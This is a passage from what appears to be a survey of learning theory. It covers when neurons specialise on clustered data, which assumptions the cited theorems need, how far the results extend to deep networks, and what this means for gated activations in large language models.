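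Some of the assumptions appear unnecessary. Glasgow trains both layers together, so the data advantage does not depend on training them one after the other, as Barzilai does. In simulations, neurons specialised on clusters with non-perpendicular features, and Barzilai's theorem holds without assumptions about the input distribution. But no single result drops all these restrictions.

The assumption about the target's form is harder to relax. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that rigorous results remain scarce for targets that depend on several directions. The main exception is targets that sum functions of one direction each, like the output of Saad and Solla's teacher network. In real data, features probably combine in more complicated ways.

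Deep networks raise further questions because they can build later features from earlier ones. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) lists two that recent work has studied, which are how features in different layers relate to one another and how to adapt gradient methods so that every layer learns. Tian extends the three stages to deep networks with an informal argument that the lowest layer learns first and the layers above it follow, but leaves the interactions between layers for later work.

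Some neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated patterns, so much recent research looks for features as directions across many neurons. The clustered experiments are still relevant because gated neurons specialised, and many large language models use gated activations such as SwiGLU. But computing a specialisation score requires knowing the true clusters and their relevant directions, which are unknown for text.
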